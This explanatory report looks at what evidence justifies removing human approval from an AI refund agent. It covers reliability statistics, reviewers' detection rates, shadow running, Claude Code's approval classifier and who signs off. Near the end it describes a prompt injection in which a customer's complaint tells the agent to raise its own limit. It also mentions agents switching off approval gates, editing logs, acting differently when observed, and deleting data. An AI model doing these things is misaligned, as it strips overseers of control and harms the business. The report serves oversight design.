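Engineers who assess driverless cars have the same problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses one failure per 100 million miles as the rate that would match an average human driver. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a failure to demonstrate that rate. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the reliability of such systems, calls it impractical to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes by mileage alone.

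Where a clean record can't rule out a severe error, the retailer has to limit the damage one could do. Taneja and Weber permanently exclude 13 of their 33 types of action from automation, including deployments and the deletion of code repositories, on the grounds that they can't be undone, however clean the record. The refund class needs a less drastic limit because each payment is small. Its weekly cap already limits the worst-case loss to just under $100,000, and a starting cap of 200 automatic refunds would limit it to just under $10,000.

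The retailer could then raise the cap as the record grew. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for driverless cars, called confidence bootstrapping, in which operators start with little exposure and expand it as safe driving accumulates. With this approach, the retailer would learn more slowly. At 200 automatic refunds a week, a run of 598 takes three weeks.

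### The Digital Apprentice promotion rule

A fixed run is not the only possible test. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, the same two researchers' proposal from June 2026, look for a correction rate that is both low and falling. They divide an agent's outputs for one skill into consecutive windows of equal size and calculate the correction rate in each. The agent moves up a tier only if it meets these conditions:

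1. The correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The latest rate is at or below a set maximum.
3. If the organization has a validated way of scoring quality, a set share of the latest outputs reaches a minimum score.
4. A person explicitly authorizes the promotion, and the system records it.

The organization chooses the window size, maximum correction rate and quality thresholds. Suppose the retailer uses windows of 250 proposals, a maximum correction rate of 2%, and a requirement that 95% of outputs score at least 0.8 out of 1. It applies the rule to the refund agent's last 1,000 proposals and to a weaker agent that issues store credit.

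| | Refund agent | Store-credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections in window 1 | 0 (0%) | 20 (8%) |
| Corrections in window 2 | 0 (0%) | 14 (5.6%) |
| Corrections in window 3 | 0 (0%) | 9 (3.6%) |
| Corrections in window 4 | 0 (0%) | 5 (2%) |
| Lower than three windows earlier? | No, 0% is not lower than 0% | Yes |
| At or below 2%? | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs in window 4 scoring at least 0.8 | 250 of 250 | 240 of 250 (96%) |
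| Eligible for authorization? | No | Yes |

The rule lets through the agent that was wrong five times in its last 250 attempts but blocks the one that made no errors. An agent that has been perfect from the start can never qualify. If the refund agent had made errors before this run, it would have been eligible after 250, 500 or 750 clean proposals. It would then have lost its eligibility at 1,000, because the comparison window would also have been clean. The obvious fix is to require only that the correction rate has not risen.

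The first condition is also weak evidence of improvement. If an agent's true error rate stayed at 2%, its latest window would still show a lower rate than the window three earlier about 44% of the time, by chance. The second condition ignores sample size. Five corrections in 250 are compatible with a true rate of about 4%, or roughly 80 wrong refunds a week. Weber and Taneja's later work on clean runs largely addresses this problem.

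Weber and Taneja's pilot did not test the promotion rule. They ran 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, on one collection of professional material, and had one language model score another's answers on six qualities. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after they gave the system structured material about a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 on new topics, and a different way of generating answers restored it. They report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and describe the pilot as an illustration of the mechanisms.

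### Asking for proof instead of approvals

An organization can also ask for independent evidence that the agent's work is sound. Khan and Kumar K S of Intel propose this for coding agents in *Soei* (2026). They treat an agent's statement that it has finished a task as a claim that needs proof from a check run after the agent's last edit, and they include a gate for each level of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required first |
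|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | None |
| L1 | Edit files, with a person's approval | A record of which edits succeeded; the share of work handed back without a check |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval at each step | Proof or a warning flag for every claim; unchecked work at or below a target; no leaked passwords or keys |
| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work | Exact file versions for every hand-off; proof for at least 95% of completion claims on a reference set; alerts when a check contradicts a claim |
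| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a policy | A signed record of each file's origin; results checked against known answers; a log that staff can replay; automatic withdrawal of autonomy if performance worsens |

The agent in Khan and Kumar K S's pilot was far from the L3 gate. They analyzed 45 sessions from one developer and found proof for only 42.2% of the coding to-dos the agent marked complete after editing. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which it edited code ended without a check. The developer may have tested some of that work separately, which the logs wouldn't show.

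The targets are proposals, and the pilot did not use them to grant any autonomy. The prototype also detects only whether a check ran, not whether it passed, so a failed test currently counts as proof. The principle still applies well to refunds. If the agent says a parcel never arrived, the log should contain a courier record that the agent looked up before proposing payment, and the retailer can check for that record automatically.

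### Why one team has kept approval in place

The developers of PegasusAI Studio, which helps scientists build and run large computing jobs on shared machines, have decided that they don't yet have enough evidence to use its agent's most autonomous setting. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three settings. In "assist", the agent only gives advice. In "approve", the default, it can read freely and edit files in the user's project, but needs approval to write elsewhere or submit a job. In "autopilot", it would act without confirmation, but the team has not moved any class of action to this setting.

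Some of the agent's results are impressive. After two failed attempts to reconstruct images of a black hole, it diagnosed the fault, rebuilt the missing software with the user's approval and completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure. But the team chose which case studies to report, and most users have been the agent's developers or collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

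Before automating an action such as resubmitting a repaired job, Thareja and colleagues want evidence that the agent can do it reliably without human correction. Studio therefore records whether the user consulted the assistant after a failure and how the next run ended, then asks the user whether the suggestion helped. The team had not yet collected any of this feedback for evaluation when it published the paper. Studio always requires approval to write outside the project folders, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions, and a good record of repairing jobs wouldn't make that safe.

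*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that switched from operator approval to automatic changes. The agent trades simulated money at live market prices and proposes changes to its own strategies each night. Over two and a half weeks, the operator approved four proposals and vetoed two. For the next five weeks, proposals took effect automatically if they passed software checks, and 56 did. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added on its own, after a median of eight days.

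Two vetoes in six decisions are compatible with a long-run veto rate of up to 73%, so the early record gave almost no basis for automation. Zhang and Li made the switch to compare the two policies, and a bad rule could do little harm because the money was simulated. The retailer, by contrast, would have paid more than 2,000 refunds in eight days.

### What breaks the inference

The calculation assumes that future claims will resemble past ones. At 2,000 refunds a week, the manager's 1,000 proposals may cover only three or four days. If those days fell in a quiet week in February, the retailer would know almost nothing about how the agent handles the Christmas rush or a new product that often arrives damaged.

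Performance can drop even over short periods. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for auditing damage claims at a delivery company. The system's accuracy was 79.6% on the cases used to develop it, 77.3% on a separate set and 76.8% on cases from a recent week. The margins of error overlap, so this decline could be due to chance.

Old evidence is worth less after conditions change, but it still has some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) models a driverless car that moves to a new setting where adverse conditions are rarer. With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence in the car from 84% to 90%, and further old evidence added little. The retailer faces harder conditions as it moves from February to Christmas, so it should probably discount its old record more heavily.

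*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that promotion rules may require a minimum observation period, evidence from several sources, and tests on unfamiliar cases. A minimum period would help most at the refund desk, where many approvals can accumulate before conditions change.

Errors may also be correlated. Suppose the 500 proposals consist of 50 groups of ten nearly identical claims, and the agent gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The retailer then has 50 independent results instead of 500, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to 5.8%. Real claims will rarely be that uniform, but correlated errors still increase the number of runs needed, so the required runs in the table are minimums. The retailer can reduce the problem by counting similar claims about one product or courier as a single result.

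Fraud is worse because fraudsters decide how often the agent faces a kind of claim it gets wrong. Suppose the agent wrongly accepts one kind of edited photograph, which ordinarily appears in one claim in 5,000. It would have an 82% chance of handling 1,000 claims without making that mistake. Once someone finds and shares the weakness, 400 such claims could arrive in a week and cost just under $20,000. A limit of one automatic refund per order wouldn't stop claims on 400 different orders, so the retailer also needs the weekly cap and a check for sudden increases in similar claims.

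The manager can also reach the required number by waiting. A clean run of 598 proposals is supposed to rule out an error rate of 0.5%, but an agent with twice that rate, making 2,000 proposals a week, would complete such a run in about 20 weeks on average. The manager's "last 1,000" may have this flaw if the count began just after a rejection and the request came as soon as the count reached a round number.

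*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) used simulations to measure the effect of repeated checking. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent reads for a particular task, and the tests compared results with and without it. A standard statistical test with a nominal error rate of 5% approved useless skills 20% to 34.5% of the time when it was rechecked after every result. Even with a test designed for continual checking, a useless skill submitted 20 times was approved at least once in 42.4% of cases. Spreading one error allowance across all the attempts reduced this to 2.4%.

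The simplest remedy is to choose the start date and the number of proposals in advance, then assess the proposals once. If the retailer wants to look every day, it can use a test like Chettupalli and Dingari's, which keeps a running score like a gambler's stake. Each favorable result increases the stake, each unfavorable one reduces it, and the skill passes if the stake reaches 20 times its starting value. A useless skill has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the retailer looks.

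If engineers adjust the refund agent after a failed attempt, the next attempt should face a stricter test, because each retry is another chance to pass by luck. The same problem arises when a company tests many action classes at once. If 100 classes all had error rates just above the tolerable level, about five would still pass at 95% confidence.

Finally, an agent may behave differently when it is observed. If it does, its record under review is a poor guide to what it will do without review.

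### Tests before launch and shadow running

Ordinary claims may also be too easy to be a good test of the agent. In the audits that Zha and colleagues studied, approving every case in the separate set would have been right 76.6% of the time, barely below the system's 77.3%. Similarly, if nearly all small refund claims are honest, an agent that paid every claim would have an almost clean record. The manager's 1,000 approvals might therefore reflect the customers' honesty more than the agent's judgment.

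Tests before launch can correct for this because the retailer chooses the cases. It could assemble 600 false claims with edited photographs, contradictory delivery records or duplicate orders, and see how many the agent accepts. That many might take years to arrive at normal rates. If the agent rejected all 600, the retailer could be 95% confident that the agent accepts fewer than 0.5% of false claims like those, but it would learn nothing about tricks no one thought to include. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* warns that evidence from a test environment is specific to that environment, so passing tests on a copy of the order system doesn't guarantee that the agent will work on the real one.

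In shadow running, the agent receives live cases and logs what it would do, but nothing carries out its choices. Hospitals use this method to evaluate medical AI, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends it because live cases can differ from stored ones in ways developers don't anticipate. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation that hid the AI's results from radiologists and clinicians, so they could not defer to it or change a patient's care because of it.

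At the refund desk, shadow running would mean hiding the agent's proposals too. Staff now see the agent's completed refund proposal and decide whether to accept it. For a trial period, some of them could decide claims from the original complaint and order record while the agent logged its own choice. Someone would then investigate every disagreement and a sample of the agreements, since the staff member and the agent could both be wrong. This takes more work than approving proposals, but a few hundred claims would let the retailer compare the agent's choices with staff decisions that the agent had not influenced.

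The retailer could also shadow-run the new rule by logging which refunds the payment system would have released without approval. That might expose mistakes in the setup, such as an order that qualified twice or a currency conversion that let through refunds above $50.

Shadow running can find such faults quickly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for plausible but false output from an agent. Its offline test had produced no false alarms but included only four harmless cases. On its first live run in shadow mode, the monitor wrongly flagged star ratings that about ten sources legitimately repeated. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the next 26 days produced no alarms. By the same formula as before, 26 clean days are compatible with a false alarm on one day in nine.

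Medical researchers have not settled how long a shadow period should last or what it should measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, cites findings that shadow trials vary widely in method and lack formal guidance. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* puts the shadow period after validation and before a pilot in which people approve each action. It also recommends considering revalidation when anyone changes the model, its instructions or its permissions.

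The refund agent went straight to human approval without a silent period, but the retailer can still run one before removing the approval step. A silent period can't show how customers will behave once they discover that small claims are paid without review. Only live automatic refunds can show that, which is another reason to start with a low weekly cap.

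## Whether reviewers' approvals can be trusted as evidence

The retailer's bounds so far assume that reviewers catch every wrong proposal. But the manager's 1,000 approvals could come from a very good agent or from staff who click "accept" without reading, and the log would look the same either way. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness in their own promotion rule, which treats a low correction rate as a sign of competence. They recommend periodic seeded checks, in which deliberately wrong proposals are placed in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them, but they don't work out how many of these checks a company needs.

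### What a correction rate measures

The correction rate is the share of proposals that reviewers reject or edit. It depends on how often the agent is wrong and on the detection rate, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch. Ignoring mistaken corrections:

correction rate = error rate × detection rate

A correction rate of 1% can therefore describe very different refund desks.

| Agent's error rate | Detection rate | Correction rate | Wrong refunds a week with review | Wrong refunds a week without review |
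|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 0 | 20 |
| 4% | 25% | 1% | 60 | 80 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 180 | 200 |

When reviewers approve a series of actions without correcting any, the number of approvals gives an upper bound on the correction rate. Dividing that bound by the share of errors reviewers catch gives an upper bound on the error rate. After 500 approvals with no corrections, the bound on the correction rate is about 0.6%. If reviewers catch a quarter of errors, the agent's error rate could be as high as 2.4%, or 48 wrong refunds a week, compared with 12 if reviewers caught every error. With all 1,000 of the manager's approvals, the bound on the error rate is 1.2%, or 24 wrong refunds a week.

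Careful reviewers sometimes reject a sound proposal, perhaps because they misread an order. If the retailer's refund staff did this once in 200 proposals, even a perfect agent would have only a 0.7% chance of 1,000 acceptances in a row, so a record with no corrections at all is slightly suspicious.

### Estimating the detection rate

Suppose the retailer places 40 wrong proposals in the queue over several weeks and staff catch ten. The estimated detection rate is 25%, but with so few checks the 95% interval is roughly 13% to 41%. After 500 clean approvals, the upper bound on the error rate could therefore be from about 1.5% to 4.7%, or 29 to 94 wrong refunds a week.

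A cautious approver would use the low end of the detection rate. The calculation then combines two uncertain figures, so to keep 95% confidence overall, the retailer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each. That raises the bound on the error rate to 5.8%, or 116 wrong refunds a week.

More checks would narrow the interval. If there were ten times as many and staff caught 100 of the 400, the bound would fall to about 3.5%, or 70 a week. More attentive reviewers would improve the evidence much more. If they caught 36 of the original 40, the bound would fall to just under 1%, or 19 a week. If they caught none of the 40, the record would give no useful bound.

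An average catch rate can also hide a kind of mistake that reviewers usually miss. Suppose 20 of the 40 seeded proposals have the wrong amount and 20 rely on edited photographs, and staff catch nine of the wrong amounts but only one of the edited photographs. The overall rate is still 25%, but if the agent's real mistakes mostly involve photographs, the relevant rate is closer to 5%. The retailer should base its seeded proposals on mistakes the agent has made and report the catch rate for each kind separately.

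The payment system must refuse to pay a seeded refund even if a reviewer approves it. Someone other than the manager should prepare the checks, because the manager wants the change. Staff can know that checks take place, but not when. Knowing about the checks may make them more careful than they were during the manager's 1,000 approvals, so a detection rate measured now can't safely be applied to those approvals. A better approach is to start a new run and seed it from the beginning.

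### How well people review agents' actions

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation research, which Weber and Taneja cite, describes how people monitor a reliable automated system less closely, especially when other tasks compete for their attention. This "complacency" affects experts as well as beginners.

In the largest recent experiment, which was in effect a seeded check, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If refund staff caught only 5% of errors, 500 clean approvals would be compatible with an error rate of 12%, or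 239 wrong refunds a week.

Refund staff may well do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to support making an automated check the default. The decline during sessions may also be partly due to which testers were left, since those who approved everything quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people caught far more. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send a harmless-looking file built from raw invoice rows. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt caught 45% of the unsafe actions. They also refused 8% of the legitimate ones, which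 makes a run of 1,000 acceptances look even stranger. But the volunteers had only 12 decisions to make, and unsafe actions were common. Refund staff might see one wrong proposal in a hundred, which makes it much harder to stay alert.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but the result suggests that a failed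 seeded check might keep reviewers alert only briefly.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people review more carefully when they have fewer requests to approve. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond its assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven. Another group first set standing rules for when the assistant could act without asking, had to ask, or could never act. They received 11 prompts on average but blocked 40% of the seven, mostly because they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily an oversight.

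Surveys suggest that attention varies with the kind of request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care in reviewing code didn't carry over to approving actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of surveyed software practitioners said they paid more attention when work was important or risky. The retailer's staff probably read refunds under $50 least carefully, so a detection rate measured across all refunds would overstate the rate for the class the manager wants to automate.

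### Claude Code's approval data and automated check

Claude Code's users approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and the company's August 2026 announcement gives 97%. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, but accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine. The approval rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

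As users gain experience and switch to automatic approval, they interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, up from about 5%. Anthropic notes that part of the move away from manual approval may just be users changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

In auto mode, a two-stage classifier replaces most of these prompts. The first stage is a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, and the second analyzes whatever the filter flags more carefully. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval.

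The classifier's error rate depends heavily on the test. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside evaluation in which the classifier did much worse than in Anthropic's own tests.

| Actions tested | Number | Classifier's errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions from Anthropic staff's work | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% | Anthropic |
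| Real actions that went beyond what a user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% | Anthropic |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 1,053 | Allowed 11% | Anthropic |
| Authorized software operations | 52 | Blocked 37% | Yang and colleagues |
| Software operations outside the authorized scope | 24 | Allowed 54% | Yang and colleagues |

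The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

The outside test was harder because users had not stated all the rules. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying to delete only the user's own. In Yang and colleagues' test of three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. When the researchers added the missing rules and repeated the checks, the share of these actions that Claude Code allowed fell from 67% to 8%. It also blocked far fewer authorized actions.

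The same difficulty would arise if the retailer used a second model to check refunds. Experienced staff may know that a particular courier marks parcels as delivered a day early, or that the company always refunds a certain faulty kettle. The checking model can't use this knowledge unless someone writes it down.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved. It allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Review of that quality would have added very little to the automated check. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions that its safety systems had flagged, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

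Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Singapore's indicators of weak review

IMDA recommends that organizations regularly audit whether human oversight works. It suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take, and looking for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. A company can easily calculate all of these from an ordinary approval log, but none of them measures how many errors reviewers catch.

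IMDA treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, while promotion rules usually treat it as a reason to give the agent more autonomy. Either reading can be right, and you can't tell which from the rate alone. The rate is also easy to distort. If managers told refund staff that too few corrections looked bad, staff could change a few words in each customer message to appear attentive.

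Response time is somewhat more useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went on making the fix rather than on closer reading. A faster review can also be a better one. Hossain and colleagues found that people who saw an organized summary decided more quickly than people who saw a full chronological log, and approved somewhat fewer unsafe actions. At the refund desk, response time is best for finding implausible cases, such as a claim approved in two seconds, which is too fast for the reviewer to have read the complaint.

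Comparing reviewers works only if most of them are doing the job properly. If nine out of ten staff accept everything, the careful one who rejects 2% is the outlier. Differences between reviewers can also arise by chance. If 1% of refunds need correcting, even a careful reviewer who handles 200 a week would make no corrections in about 13% of weeks.

### Does a high approval rate justify automation?

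A common rule of thumb is that a company can stop reviewing a kind of action once people approve 90% or 95% of the agent's proposals. The best argument for it is that review at that point takes a lot of effort and prevents little. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, add that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, so frequent approval requests create a safety problem.

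The formula supports part of this argument. Removing the reviewers lets through only the errors they now catch. In all three rows of the first table, that is 20 more wrong refunds a week, whether the reviewers catch every error or one in ten. A low correction rate therefore limits how many more errors would get through without reviewers under similar conditions, even when nobody knows the detection rate.

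But 90% and 95% are poor thresholds for the refund desk. Suppose each review takes two minutes and staff time costs $25 an hour. Reviewing 2,000 refunds a week then costs about $1,670. An approval rate of 95% means 100 corrections, and if each one prevents a $30 loss, review saves $3,000. On these figures, review would cost more than it saved only if the approval rate exceeded about 97%. For a database deletion, which might cost a company far more than $30, even a 99.9% threshold could be too low.

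The manager's record is well above 97%. Reviewers made no corrections in 1,000 proposals, so they probably catch at most six errors a week, worth less than $300. The financial case for ending routine review is therefore reasonable even if the reviewers are inattentive. But the retailer still doesn't know how many wrong refunds it is already paying. If reviewers catch a quarter of errors, another 18 a week could be going unnoticed, and the approvers of the change should know that before they accept the agent's performance as good enough.

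The main reply to the rule of thumb is that poor review may be a reason to improve the review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt gave users too little information about what the command would do, and a reviewer who sees only a script's name, for instance, can't make an informed decision about it.

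Better information seems to help reviewers reject unsafe actions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best interface quoted the user's original restriction, showed the exact action, and explained how earlier steps had led to it. People who used it approved 24% of unsafe actions, against 55% with a conventional prompt, but they took about twice as long and refused more legitimate actions. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, and the benefit of organizing it better was uncertain. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were also less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped it when it did something unexpected.

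A clearer display may not make reviewers more accurate, though. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A company that redesigns its approval screen should therefore run seeded checks before and after, rather than rely on whether reviewers like the new version.

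For small refunds, even a successful redesign might not be worth its cost. Suppose the agent makes 48 errors a week and better review raises the share caught from 25% to 75%, but takes twice as long. Staff would catch 24 more wrong refunds, worth $720 at $30 each, for an extra $1,670 in wages. If the average refund were $300, the same improvement would save $7,200 and clearly be worthwhile. For credit refusals, the law matters as well as cost, because a reviewer who merely clicks "accept" may not legally count as a human decision-maker.

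To find out whether the agent is good enough, the retailer could have someone outside the refund desk thoroughly investigate 300 randomly chosen refunds that staff have already approved, instead of reviewing every small refund more carefully. If all 300 were correct, the retailer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved refunds are wrong, however attentive the original reviewers were. Since those reviewers have corrected nothing in 1,000 proposals, the agent's own error rate is probably not much higher.

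## Who signs off

Someone at the retailer must decide whether the evidence justifies letting the agent pay small refunds without review. Almost everyone who understands that evidence has a stake in the decision, from the manager who would save on staff to the reviewers who might lose their work. Many companies seem unsure who should approve such changes. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. More than half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control.

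### What each person can judge

No single person at the retailer knows enough to judge the whole request, and each has some reason to lean one way.

| Role | At the retailer | Can judge | Interest that may bias the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Refund desk manager | How the desk works and what review costs | Gains the saved labor |
| Business owner, who bears the loss | The same manager, according to the change request | Whether the desk can absorb the losses | Will accept more risk if the losses fall on another budget |
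| Technical lead | Engineer who maintains the agent | Whether the limits work and the gate can go back on | Built the agent and wants it to succeed |
| Security | Security engineer | What the agent's credentials allow and how an attacker could misuse them | Takes the blame for a breach but gets no credit for savings |
| Independent reviewer | Fraud analyst in finance | Whether the evidence supports the claimed error rate | Answers for fraud losses, so may be too cautious |
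| Final approver | Finance director | Whether the company should accept the remaining risk | Has a cost target and may rely on the manager's summary |

The manager's double role is the main problem. Reviewing 2,000 refunds a week costs about $1,670. If the desk keeps the money saved by ending review, while wrong refunds come out of a general company account, the manager comes out ahead even if losses rise by $5,000 a week. Charging wrong refunds to the desk's own budget would largely fix this. The manager might still be too optimistic, because the saving appears every week and most wrong refunds go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.

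AWS names two approvers for an autonomy increase, the technical lead and the business owner. At the retailer, these would be the engineer who built the agent and the manager who asked for the change. The retailer therefore needs at least one more signature, from someone who gains nothing if the change goes ahead.

IMDA suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves, which is a useful limit on the final approver. By the same reasoning, someone who is allowed to spend $5,000 a week should not be able to let an agent pay out almost $100,000.

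### Reviewers and vendors

The staff who review refunds know the claims best, but they also produce the record used to decide whether their work continues. In Taneja and Weber's scheme, where a rejection resets the count of clean approvals, a worried reviewer could delay the change for months by occasionally rejecting a sound refund, and a bored one could speed it up by accepting everything. The manager, who presumably sets their shifts, could also press them to approve doubtful claims until the count is complete.

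The fraud analyst, not the manager, should therefore decide whether each rejection was justified. It would also help to tell the reviewers before the count begins what work they will have afterwards. The reviewers probably shouldn't have a veto, but the approvers should hear their objections directly.

If the retailer bought its agent, some of the evidence will come from a vendor that wants customers to automate more and chooses which tests to publish. The agent may do much worse on the retailer's own claims than in those tests, just as Claude Code's classifier did much worse in an outside test.

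IMDA advises companies to ask vendors for disclosures about an agent's capabilities and for features such as logs of its tool calls. If a vendor can't provide them, a company should consider another product or a narrower use. The retailer should also assemble its own test claims and keep the correct answers private, since a vendor that saw them could tune the agent to pass.

### Keeping the agent out of the decision

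EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that, of the organizations surveyed, 41% let agents make or approve major business decisions and 99% had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention. If a company lets an agent approve routine change requests, that agent could end up approving a change to itself.

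Suppose the refund agent could edit its own limit. A customer could hide an instruction in a complaint the agent reads, telling it to raise the limit to $5,000, an attack known as prompt injection. While the approval gate is in place and the agent can't alter it, the instruction can only produce a bad proposal, which a person may reject. If the agent can change the setting, one complaint could remove the person from every later refund.

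Even without an attacker, a refund agent told to clear a backlog might treat the approval gate as an obstacle and switch it off. The agent at PocketOS similarly deleted data while trying to fix a routine fault.

The agent also should not be able to raise its own autonomy indirectly by editing its logs, rewriting its instructions, choosing which of its cases go into the evidence, or creating a second agent with wider permissions. Having another agent approve the change is not much better than self-approval if both run on the same model, because they may make the same mistakes.

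One of IMDA's case studies shows how agents can end up setting each other's controls. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents, which select the data that its public-facing agent, Howard, may use. Employees vet messages from outsiders before Howard receives them, and the company expects this check to become unnecessary as Howard improves. Ending the check would give Howard more autonomy, so people should make that decision without delegating any part of it to the internal agents.

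### AI that prepares or checks the evidence

AI can still do much of the preparation. Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's case studies, built a system that answers security and compliance questionnaires from a company's own documents. At a large financial institution in Hong Kong, it cut a task that took more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. During early development, it gave inaccurate answers because some of the documents had expired. Cyber Sierra fixed this by recording each document's version and expiry date so the system used only current ones. An AI that assembled the retailer's change request could make the same mistake by citing tests of an older model.

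Cyber Sierra also has a second model check whether the evidence supports each answer, and the system stops if an answer still fails after three attempts. This catches unsupported statements, but a checker that is given only the selected evidence can't detect what is missing from it.

AI may be more useful for questioning the evidence. In *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, Kobie (2026) reports on a trial comparing AI agents with human accountants and notes that concerns remain. A bad question wastes a few minutes, but a false statement in the evidence could mislead every approver. At the refund desk, an AI might ask why the manager's count starts on a particular Tuesday or why it includes no claims from December.

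The approvers should also check some of the raw records. The fraud analyst could open 20 randomly chosen cases and have ordinary software recount the totals from the log. The agent's explanation of why it paid a claim deserves less weight because, as IMDA warns, it may not reflect how the agent actually made the decision.

### Who decides under the published frameworks

IMDA, as a government agency, has the most official standing of the bodies that have published on this, though its framework is guidance. It illustrates how a company might divide responsibility among four groups:

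- Senior decision-makers set the goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and escalation process.
- Product teams design, test and monitor agents, and control phased rollouts.
- Cybersecurity teams set baseline guardrails and regularly test the defenses.
- Users follow the policies, attend training and report problems.

None of these lists covers who may remove an approval gate. Removing one fits better under permitted uses than under rollouts, because the company is accepting a new risk, and that would make it a decision for senior people. An engineer could still argue that it is part of a rollout, which product teams control.

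In a case study presented by IMDA, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for agents that draft research and analysis for internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for responsible use and human oversight, and a technology risk team advises on controls. The AI Factory, which built the application, handles updates through standard change management. The people who use the drafts must review them first. If PwC wanted to end that review, the use case owner would be the obvious person to decide. The case study describes the risk team as assessing and advising, and doesn't mention a veto. An owner who wanted to save time could therefore be in much the same position as the refund desk manager.

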